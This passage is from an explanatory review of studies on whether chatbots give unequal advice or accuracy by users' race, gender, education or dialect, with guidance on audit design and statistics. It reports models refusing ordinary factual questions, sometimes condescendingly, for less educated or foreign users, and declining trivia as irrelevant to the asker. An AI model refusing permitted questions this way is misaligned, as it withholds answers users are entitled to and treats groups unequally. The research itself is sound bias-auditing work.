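The studies also recorded different things. Kearney and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer, while Neplenbroek and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely word and recorded the final answer. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% for one group and 67% for another. The first method would detect the difference, but the second would miss it because both groups would get a "Yes". A chatbot that picks its words partly at random would still give a "No" to three more people in every hundred in the second group. Recording only final answers can also exaggerate a gap. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, everyone in one group would get a "Yes" and everyone in the other a "No".

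The results also depend on the choice of questions. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues took a larger pool of questions and kept the versions about which each model was most uncertain. A model's answer is easiest to change when the model is uncertain, so these questions are useful for detecting bias but don't reliably show how often it would affect answers to ordinary questions. The later study drew on the same benchmark, but questions that were borderline for the first two models may have been easier for its three models.

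Finally, the figure of 2.5 in 50 is a net figure, so it may understate the gaps on particular questions. If a model says "Yes" to women more often on one question and less often on another, both questions count as sensitive, but the two shifts cancel out in an average over 50 questions. But the averages that Kearney and colleagues report are also small. Their charts of yes-or-no bias by race and gender reach about 0.1 in log-odds, which is enough to move a probability from 50% to 52.5%.

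Both studies can be right, because a conversation history shifts these models' answers in ways that differ reliably between groups, but the average shift is small. Neither study tested open-ended advice, where quality could vary more. The results also don't carry over to other cues. Born and colleagues found far larger salary gaps using only a first name and pronouns, and other researchers have found that a stated identity and a real conversation can push a model's advice in different directions.

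### Topic as a proxy for identity

If models are bad at guessing who someone is from one conversation, something else may cause the gaps in their advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted each model's advice from users' traits, the topic of the earlier conversation and features of its language, such as emotion, politeness and ease of reading. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. In the second dataset, the regression explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Users who had chatted about luxury travel got higher recommendations, and those who had asked about budget travel or job hunting got lower ones.

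The researchers also compared pairs of PRISM users. The average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to the two was:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added more than $170 to the average difference between two people's figures, while changing the group added at most $14. This understates the importance of group, because a small systematic gap between groups barely changes this kind of average. If salaries follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of $1,300 used above, a $360 gap between two groups would raise the average difference between their members by less than $30. Topic still matters more than group, but most of the variation comes from neither, since two people from the same group who had discussed the same broad topic still got figures about $1,500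 apart.

Topic can nevertheless be a proxy for identity, because people in different groups talk about different things. In PRISM, younger users discussed job hunting more often, which may help explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Women and non-binary users got more liberal answers on politics, and they more often discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity, a topic that led to such answers. The salary explanation may not hold for other models. Kearney and colleagues used the same conversations with different models and found that *older* users got the lower salary recommendations.

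Users' choice of topic also accounts for only part of the gaps. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the influence of users' traits fell by an average of 14%. The fall averaged only about 7% in PRISM, where users had the most freedom to choose a topic, and was generally larger in the second dataset, where most users had received their opening question from the researchers. If choice of topic were the main cause, the fall should be largest in PRISM. The remaining influence could come from writing style, from differences within the broad topics, or from the model's guesses about identity. Even a poor guess might produce a gap of a few hundred dollars.

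A gap in advice between groups still matters to the people affected when it arises through topic. If young users ask about job hunting more often, and job hunting lowers the salary a model recommends, then young users get lower recommendations whether or not the model guesses their age. The topic does not justify the lower figure, because the user has already given the job, the city and their experience, and an earlier chat about job hunting does not change what the job pays.

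Some gaps of this kind are justified. If more older users have mentioned a heart condition, older users should get more warnings when they ask about chest pain. A gap is justified if a good adviser would take the earlier conversation into account when answering the same question. Several effects in the 2026 study don't meet this standard. For instance, users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, and the researchers had no intuitive explanation for this.

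By the same standard, irrelevant context harms individuals more than group averages show. Recommended salaries differed by as much as $20,000 between conversation histories. Someone who plans a cheap holiday and then asks about pay may get a lower figure whatever their background, and this effect would be largely invisible in a comparison of group averages.

The cause also affects which remedies can work. A model that reacts to the topic will not necessarily stop if told to disregard the user's identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues told two models to reflect on possible biases from inferred or stated traits and to be fair to every group. This cut the number of significant differences on political questions from 13 to 1, but the number stayed at 10 on benefits questions and 12 on salary questions. The average salary gap between the groups furthest apart went from $337 to $339.

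## How to test for unequal advice

To tell whether a chatbot gives unequal advice, or whether an instruction to be fair has helped, a researcher has to separate the effect of the user's identity from everything else that changes the chatbot's answers. A counterfactual audit does this by keeping the request the same and changing only the user's identity. It therefore doesn't measure any gap that arises because groups write different requests.

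### Building a counterfactual audit

A test starts with requests whose right answer does not depend on the trait being tested. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used salary requests that gave the job, company, city, education and experience, so race and gender had no legitimate bearing on the answer. Medical requests need more care because the right answer can depend on gender. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of extreme tiredness and nausea, which are not an emergency for most men but are heart attack symptoms in many women. A model that sent more women than men with these symptoms to hospital would be giving good advice.

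A single name cannot stand for a whole group, because it also hints at age and social class. An audit should use dozens of names or earlier conversations as cues for each group, and include a version of every request with no cue. The audit also needs two checks, both of which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes for a different kind of test. The first is to run the same version twice, which should show no gap in the advice. The second is to make a change that ought to matter, such as adding that a user who asks about a medicine is pregnant, and confirm that the audit detects a gap.

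Because chatbots pick their words partly at random, the researcher should collect several answers to each version. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how much this helps. Let x be the score a model would average on a question over endless attempts, and σ² the variance between attempts. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

(Var(x) + mean σ² / K) / n.

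Asking each question more than once reduces only the second term, the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where answers are right or wrong and the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, so after a few it is better to add questions. Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely word, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can make scores vary more from question to question.

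The last steps are to score the answers and compare the scores.

### Measuring the gap

Let s(A, i) be the average score on question i when the cue points to group A, and s(B, i) the same for group B. The mean gap over n questions is

mean gap = Σᵢ [s(A, i) − s(B, i)] / n.

The standard error of the mean gap is the standard deviation of the n differences divided by √n. A mean gap more than about twice its standard error is significant at the 5% level.

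A mean gap of zero can hide large changes on individual questions if they cancel out. The flip rate counts them:

flip rate = (number of questions whose answer changes with the cue) / n.

Randomness also causes flips. If a model answers "Yes" 80% of the time regardless of who asks, two answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A flip rate between different cues is therefore hard to interpret without the rate between two runs that use the same cue.

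A developer can close a mean gap by making advice worse for the group that gets the best of it. The worst-group score does not reward this, because it is simply the lowest of the groups' averages:

worst-group score = min over groups g of s̄(g).

The lowest of several noisy averages tends to be below its true value. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of four groups, and each group gets its own 500 questions. The lowest of the four results will average about 78%, although no group is worse off.

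With more than two groups, researchers can fit a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effect of the group from the difficulty of the question:

s(g, i) = μ + α(g) + δ(i) + ε(g, i).

Here μ is the overall average, α(g) is the effect of belonging to group g, δ(i) is how much easier or harder question i is than average, and ε is the remaining noise. The question is a "random effect", meaning the analysis treats the δ's as draws from a bell curve centered on zero, which represents all the questions a user might have asked. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) sets out this formula for comparing language models, but it works equally well for comparing groups of users. With two groups and no missing answers, it gives the same result as comparing the groups question by question.

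An audit should also include a random effect for each name or conversation. Without one, a single odd name that appears in thousands of requests can look like strong evidence about a whole race.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for one group and 78% for another. The number of questions needed to detect this gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where δ is the gap (0.02) and V is the variance. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

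If each group gets different questions, the variances of the two scores add up:

V = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.3316,

and n is about 6,500 questions per group. If both groups get the same questions, only the questions on which the result changes matter. Suppose the cue turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Then

V = 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02² = 0.0796,

and n is about 1,560. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong answers, has a slightly different formula that gives about 1,570. Pairing cuts the number of questions by three-quarters because a question that is hard for one group is usually hard for the other, so its difficulty drops out of the comparison. Small gaps remain expensive to detect. If 8% of answers still changed but the gap were only one point, the audit would need about 6,300 paired questions.

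These figures assume that the questions are independent, but audits often break this assumption by generating many requests from a few templates. Tonneau and colleagues' 4,440 health requests, for example, combine 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care. If the wording hardly matters, the set holds little more information than 185 questions would. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating related questions as a group. Miller found that it was three times the ordinary standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Some published gaps reported as statistically significant are therefore probably noise.

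### Correcting for multiple comparisons

An audit that compares every pair of four racial groups runs six tests. If there are no real gaps and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation it was 19%, because comparisons that share a group tend to produce false alarms together. Most audits also repeat the comparisons over several topics, models and cues, and can easily reach a hundred tests.

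The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. With six tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5%. Suppose the six p-values are 0.004, 0.009, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. With no correction, four of the gaps are significant. One remains significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm, and all four under Benjamini–Hochberg.

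Bonferroni or Holm is suitable when researchers plan to claim that a particular product treats a particular group badly, and Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable when they are searching broadly for problems to investigate further. With any of these methods, researchers have to count every comparison they make, including those they don't publish.

### OpenAI's test of names

Eloundou and colleagues replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations while varying the user's stored name. The names were typical of women or men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all now superseded. The language model GPT-4o graded the answers, so researchers did not have to read private chats. It also sorted about a million messages by subject, and roughly a third fell into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or identifying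 medical symptoms.

The researchers looked for a quality gap by having GPT-4o mini answer 100,000 random messages while varying the user's name. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The ratings for women and men differed by less than 0.1%, and the largest difference between racial groups was 0.15%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

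A separate test looked for harmful stereotypes. GPT-4o saw two answers to the same message, without knowing which name had produced which, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. The score for a message is

h = P(the answers fit the stereotype) − P(the answers fit its reverse).

The subtraction removes pairs that fit a stereotype by chance. For example, one user asked for "5 simple projects for ece". When the user was named Anthony, ChatGPT took "ece" to mean electrical and computer engineering 95% of the time and early childhood education 5% of the time. When the user was named Ashley, the split was about even. If the grader marks every pair in which Ashley gets education projects and Anthony gets engineering projects as harmful, h is roughly 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45. If both names had produced an even split, h would be zero.

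According to OpenAI, the rate of harmful stereotypes was around 0.1% overall and reached about 1% in some domains with older models. Requests to write a story had the highest rate. The researchers also compared four models on 19 tasks before and after reinforcement learning, and the rate was about a fifth as high afterwards.

Human raters checked the grader on about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison. For gender, the grader and the average rater agreed on the direction of the stereotype 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.86. Agreement was 74% for Black and white names, 68% for Asian and white names, and only 42% for Hispanic and white names. The low rates of racial stereotyping are therefore much less certain than the figures for gender.

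The finding of equal quality is also weaker than it looks, because human reviewers checked stereotypes and features of style but not the quality ratings. Rating answers one at a time tends to miss some kinds of worse advice. If a chatbot tells a woman to ask for $90,000 and a man to ask for $95,000, both answers can get full marks for accuracy and clarity. Born and colleagues found gaps of this kind by comparing the recommended figures.

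Direct comparisons of answers showed small differences. GPT-4o judged the answer to the user with a female name to use simpler language in about 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. In career advice, it judged the answer to the user with a male name to be more detailed and more focused on long-term planning in about 52% of pairs. However, human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about features such as simple language.

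A test of names can miss much of what distinguishes groups of users. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups write differently and about different things, and that changing a name does not capture this. They replayed only the first message of each chat, so their test would miss bias that builds up over a conversation. They also removed messages that revealed the user's gender or race, and analysed refusals separately. Changing names also cannot test for bias related to disability. In a smaller test with stated identities, profiles that mentioned a hearing or visual impairment led to few harmful stereotypes in most of the 12 tasks but to more in career advice.

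The results also depend on ChatGPT's system prompt. When the name came from a profile the user had written, the system prompt included an instruction that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. The same names might have a larger effect on a chatbot without such an instruction.

### Different cues, different results

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether the choice of cue affects an audit's conclusions. They took 501 requests for advice on health, salaries and law, expanded them to 14,440, and added cues to race and gender, which produced 14.8 million prompts. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. There were four types of cue:

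- a first name in the chatbot's stored memory, from one of three lists
- an earlier conversation by a real person who had reported their race and gender, from one of two datasets
- a memory that stated the trait, such as "User is a Black male"
- a translation of the request into African American English (AAE), as a cue to race only

A native speaker of AAE checked every translated phrase and corrected 2 out of 546.

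For each request, the researchers measured how far adding a cue shifted the answer. They then calculated how strongly these shifts correlated between cues to the same race. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues had the same pattern of effects across the requests.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Two sets of earlier conversations | 0.92 |
| Names and stated identity | 0.84 |
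| Earlier conversations and other types of cue | about 0.7 |
| AAE and other types of cue | 0.49 |

The high correlations between lists at the top of the table may mostly reflect the line of text added to the prompt. When the researchers compared Black and white users with the same type of cue, the shifts also had a correlation of 0.98, so adding a name changed the answers in much the same way whatever race the name suggested. The type of cue mattered more than the race, since the correlation was only 0.66 for users of the same race with different types of cue.

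The gaps between groups also changed depending on the cue. The researchers tested nine combinations of model and topic. For race, they found at least one pair of cues that gave significant gaps in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations, and they found the same number for gender. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the direction that most cues pointed to in each combination 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

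Many of these reversals are small. Depending on the cue, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries to Black users that were between 0.1% lower and 1.8% higher than those it recommended to white users. The range was wider for medical advice, where GPT-5.2 was between 0.7% less likely and 7.7% more likely to tell Black users to see a doctor, and for OLMo's salaries, which were between 8% lower and 0.6% higher for Black users. When the true gap is close to zero, a different cue can easily reverse its sign, and the sign gives a user little information. The majority direction is also a questionable reference, because three of the cues were lists of names that nearly always agreed with one another.

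This is partly because models recognise some cues far better than others. When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99% of Black users from a stated identity. They identified 15% and 10% respectively from AAE. The figure ranged from 5% to 36% for names, depending on the model and the list, and was below 2% for earlier conversations. But a gap can appear even when a model doesn't recognise the user's race. OLMo never guessed from AAE that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Dialect changes the wording of the request, and a model can respond to that wording without connecting it to race.

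Weeber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with six cues, seven models and 10.5 million answers. They tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, or 24 comparisons for each cue. A name in the system prompt produced significant differences in only one of the 24, while an identity stated in the user's own message produced them in 20. Real earlier conversations produced them in nine, but some of those differences may come from the conversations' topics, because the researchers used only five conversations per group and did not control the topics.

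A study that uses a single cue therefore supports a conclusion only about that cue, not about the whole group. OpenAI's finding of equal quality applies to users whose name ChatGPT knows, and names in the system prompt had the weakest effect of the six cues that Weeber and colleagues tested. Studies that state the user's identity outright probably overstate the differences found in ordinary use, because a model may take the statement as a request to tailor the answer, and few people mention their race when they ask about overtime pay.

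Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues to a user's identity that occur in real conversations and reporting the result for each one, because an average over all of them would not describe any actual user. For example, a Black user who writes in standard English may get different advice from one who writes in African American English.

### Deciding which answer is worse

An answer key is the simplest standard where one exists, but most requests for advice have no single right answer. Even when there is one, a response can match the key and still be condescending or leave out a useful option.

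For open-ended advice, experts can write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include and mistakes it should avoid. They mark each answer against the rubric without knowing who the user was. This is slow and expensive. Kempermann and colleagues decided against having human experts rate the safety of health and financial advice, partly because they would have needed extensive training to agree with one another.

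Researchers often use a language model as the grader instead, since it can mark a hundred thousand answers. But model graders have their own biases. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4o strongly favoured an answer because of its position, so they ran every comparison in both orders. When they labelled each answer with the user's group, GPT-4o classed almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the group labels. They solved this by hiding the groups and replacing users' names in the answers with a placeholder.

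A grader's mistakes can shrink a real gap or create a false one. Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If 10% of one group's answers are bad and 20% of another's are, the grader will fail

0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 17% and 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 24%,

so a gap of ten points looks like seven. Now suppose that 10% of answers are bad in both groups, but the grader wrongly fails 15% of good answers for the second group, perhaps because it dislikes their dialect. It will then fail 17% and 21.5%, a gap of 4.5 points that does not exist. Checking the grader against experts on a sample of answers can reveal this problem, but only if the sample is large enough to estimate its mistakes for each group separately.

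A grader that knows nothing about the user can miss advice that is bad only for a particular person. This is why safety scores in Kempermann and colleagues' study fell from about 5 out of 7 to about 3 when the grader, OpenAI's o3, also read a description of a highly vulnerable user. People with professional experience in health care or finance had invented the users, at three levels of vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be in debt, isolated and chronically ill. Financial advice scored between 5 and 6 for users of low vulnerability, and health advice scored about 4 for users of medium vulnerability.

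A standard counterfactual audit would find no gap here, because every user got the same answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to the request. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and the other used the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. With the extra facts, the score for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to nearly 4, but it was still about a point lower than the score from a grader who knew nothing about those users.

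These results may partly reflect the kind of oversensitivity that Eloundou and colleagues found. A grader that has just read about a lonely, indebted, chronically ill person may mark down almost any advice. To check this, researchers could grade answers tailored to one vulnerable user against the description of another whose risks are different. If the scores did not change, the grader would be reacting to vulnerability in general instead of to the advice.

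Researchers can also simulate the results of following the advice, for example by calculating how much wealth a recommended savings rate would produce by retirement. These results are easy to compare between groups, but they depend on assumptions about investment returns and whether people follow the advice.

### Tests with real users

Even a careful audit with invented users can miss what happens in a real account, where the chatbot may have months of stored memories. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 800 Americans, half ChatGPT users and half Gemini users, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each person pasted the same 13 prompts into their own account and copied the answers into a survey.

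The answers varied much more in users' accounts than in a test without accounts. One model, asked to recommend companies, named Tesla 93% of the time when the researchers queried it directly but only 35% of the time in users' accounts. Users also received a wider range of answers than the researchers did on two medical exam questions. However, the paper doesn't report whether the answers were better for some groups than for others. Invented user profiles produced even more variation than real accounts did, so an audit that relies on invented profiles may exaggerate the effects of personalization.

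Real users can also judge whether an answer suits them. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers interviewed 21 people as they used a personalized research assistant, to find errors that automatic scores miss. All 21 were computer scientists, so the study could not compare social groups.

Tests that combine real accounts, self-reported traits and a measure of quality are very rare. Other audits use datasets of real conversations that include self-reported traits, but the researchers replay the conversations to a model that the person never used for the question at hand. One obstacle is the cost of recruiting enough people. In a study like Wang and colleagues', each chatbot has only 100 users per group, which is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Detecting a five-point gap would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

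## Accuracy and refusals on questions with known answers

Tests with an answer key cost less than tests with real users and don't need a judge to rate the quality of the answers. Researchers can also count how often the model declines to answer.

### Short biographies and wrong answers

In the best-known study of this kind, Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with different short user biographies placed before them, and also with no biography. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions.

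The main experiment had four invented users. Dr Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, and Jimmy is a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing and fixing old cars. Dr Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English, and Alexei is a Russian villager with little education whose English is also poor.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than with no biography. The effects were weaker on SciQ, where Claude was clearly less accurate for the less educated users, but Llama 3's drop was significant only for Alexei, a less educated non-native speaker, and only at a lenient 10% level. GPT-4's drops were too small to be significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for Alexei.

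Jimmy and Sharon differ in much more than education, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same language. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
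| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Only Claude showed the expected pattern. Its accuracy fell by a few points for the less educated American and by 26 points on science questions for the less educated Iranian. None of GPT-4's differences were significant. Llama 3 did far worse on science questions when given any biography, and almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. The extra text itself seems to have lowered Llama 3's accuracy, regardless of whom it described.

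A further experiment compared users from the US, Iran and China. For the highly educated users, the researchers adapted real biographies of PhD students and changed the names. Country made essentially no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 or Llama 3 for these users. Claude was less accurate for Iranians on both tests, but on TruthfulQA it was more accurate for Chinese users than with no biography. It was also about 2 points less accurate on TruthfulQA for women than for men, although only the name differed. With less educated users, accuracy on science questions fell by 2 or 3 points for GPT-4 and 12 to 15 for Llama 3, regardless of country. Claude's accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points for Americans, 11 to 13 for Chinese users and about 16 for Iranians.

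### Who got refusals

Claude declined to choose an answer 3.61% of the time when given no user biography and 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users. Neither trait alone had this effect, as the rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreign users. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of the time for every group.

Many of Claude's refusals were on topics such as nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks. In one case, a less educated user from abroad asked which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on. Claude replied that the question was unrelated to the interests he had mentioned, such as fishing. It answered the same question correctly for every other user.

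The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Claude refused between 3% and 11% of the questions from less educated users, so about 1% to 5% of all its answers to them were condescending refusals.

In some of these cases, Claude may have been playing the character in the biography rather than mocking the user. The prompt didn't explain why the biography was there. When a user with a folksy biography asked about amniotic eggs, for example, Claude replied in dialect that its own schooling had been mostly practical. Some of the mocking replies also contain the right answer, such as one that tells "Alexei" in broken English that the answer is a bar graph. The count of refusals may therefore include a few correct answers.

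Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote most of the biographies and that these are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. They also note that people seldom give chatbots a biography of themselves, although a chatbot's stored memory may hold similar information.

### Newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study at the AAAI conference in March 2026, but developers have long since replaced all three models it tested. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026.

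The closest repeat is *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on five sets of factual questions along with a one-line description of the person asking. The newest models were Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Every test included an instruction to act as an objective question-answering assistant, because the researchers had found this made the models steadier.

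Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia fell from 88% to 60% when it was given a description of a random person. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 changed by less than one point on trivia, but fell by 3 to 9 points on yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical research. The descriptions were of people such as an aspiring shipbroker, so the losses show that irrelevant personal details can hurt accuracy, but not that models discriminate against a group.

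The nearest equivalent to education was reading level, which the researchers tested only on Claude models. On very hard science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 48.5% right for users with a basic reading level and 53.8% for advanced readers. On trivia, it was equally accurate for both groups. The user's attitude to evidence mattered much more. On short, obscure factual questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 32% to about 15% for users who demanded proof of everything, and also for users who believed anything. A demand for proof may make a model less likely to give a definite answer, but that can't explain the similar drop for credulous users.

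Akpinar and colleagues also analysed 2,000 cases in which the description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person asking. For example, when a user described as a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied that this had nothing to do with swimming. In 35 cases, the model took on the user's identity, as Claude 3 Opus seems to have done with the amniotic eggs.

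These results suggest that the problem shrank quickly between 2024 and 2025 on easy questions and more slowly on hard ones. A 2026 audit of career advice found no refusals. The 11% refusal rate is therefore not a reliable description of today's chatbots.

### Questions in dialect

Dialect is a more common cue to a user's identity than a biography. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used software to rewrite about 35,000 multiple-choice questions in the grammar of six varieties of English, leaving the answer options unchanged. GPT-4o mini was 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate when the questions were in African American English (AAE), depending on the test, and 1.6 to 3.1 points less accurate in Singaporean English.

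The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, a drop in accuracy of up to 20%, but that figure counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. A model can only do worse on those questions, so every lucky guess that it fails to repeat looks like harm from dialect. For example, Gemma 2B, the smallest model, got 34.1% right in both standard and Singaporean English on a broad exam with four options per question. In Singaporean English it missed 21.6% of the questions it had got right in standard English, so it must have got about as many others right that it had previously missed.

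Pan and colleagues also applied grammar rules one at a time. Three rules did much of the damage:

- "it" in place of "there", as in "it's a bank on the corner"
- leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, as in "she a nurse"
- "y'all" in place of "you"

Each rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the full dialect's drop on the questions where it applied, and for 64% to 85% in the American dialects. The first two rules can make a sentence ambiguous, but "y'all" is hard to misunderstand. Some of the drop may therefore come from changing a familiar question in any way. Making equally small changes to the questions in standard English would show how much.

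Tests that use software to rewrite questions may also understate the effect of real dialect. Grammar rules don't capture the phrases people choose, and multiple-choice options help a model that has only partly understood the question. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, had 13 AAE speakers rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, maths, logic and planning. One rewrite, for instance, said to "wrap it up" where the original asked for the answer to be encoded in a certain way. Other AAE speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and speakers of standard English checked that no information was missing.

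With the problems in AAE, the average success rate across models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. When the researchers instead applied grammar rules to the same problems, performance fell notably less, even with the rules at their most extreme. Results for some of the stronger models were:

| Model | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
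| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% |

About 80% of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap came from one type of problem, working out how long a set of overlapping tasks would take. Its success rate on these problems fell from 78% to 31%, but only from 76% to 66% when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning seems to help a lot, and most leading chatbots now reason before answering hard questions.

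The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dialect. The standard English problems came from well-known benchmarks that the models may have seen in training, while the AAE versions were new. A fresh rewrite in standard English might also have lowered the scores.

The gap persists in newer models. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Mini and several open models on a modified version of the same problems. All the model families, large and small, did worse in AAE. The researchers suspected that the cause was how models split unfamiliar spellings into tokens, so they forced the models to read one character at a time. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, which suggests that this splitting is not the main cause.

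### English as a second language

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies combined poor English with foreign origin. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied only the English. They had a model translate real requests from Chinese-speaking users into English at different levels of proficiency, and tested 34 open models on 5,000 of the translations. The requests were for writing such as letters and summaries, which has no answer key, so another language model rated the responses from 1 to 5.

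The researchers scored each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on a quality was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better, while making the model ten times larger improved answers by about 0.21 points. The models rarely copied a user's spelling mistakes, but they did reproduce a limited vocabulary or poor organisation, which is a problem for someone who wants a chatbot to make a letter sound more fluent.

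Part of this gap comes from missing information. One of the two qualities with the largest effects was "content", and at its lowest level the translator was told to make the ideas vague or off-topic. Any adviser would do worse with a vaguer request. Spelling and punctuation had the other large effect. Grammar had a smaller effect, and in a follow-up test with pairs of similar requests, better grammar was associated with worse answers. Zhou and colleagues had human raters check 100 of the model's ratings, and the two sets agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.55.

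### A stated identity compared with a dialect

The sentence-completion experiment by Haq and Saldías seems to contradict the research on dialect. In some requests, written in standard English, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Other requests stated no identity and gave the instruction in African American English (AAE), Singaporean English or standard English. Users who said they were Black got more refusals than those who said they were white or who wrote in AAE, and the answers they received were slightly further from the original Wikipedia text.

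The dialect looks helpful mainly because it is compared with requests that state an identity. A request in standard English with no stated identity did about as well as the request in AAE on both measures. The experiment is therefore better evidence that stating an identity can hurt performance than that dialect improves it.

Qwen never refused, and nearly all of Gemma's refusals were mild. They were usually requests for the full prompt rather than references to a safety policy. These requests were sensible because the models had to complete fragments such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The treatment was still unequal, since the same fragment could get a completion for one user and a question for another.

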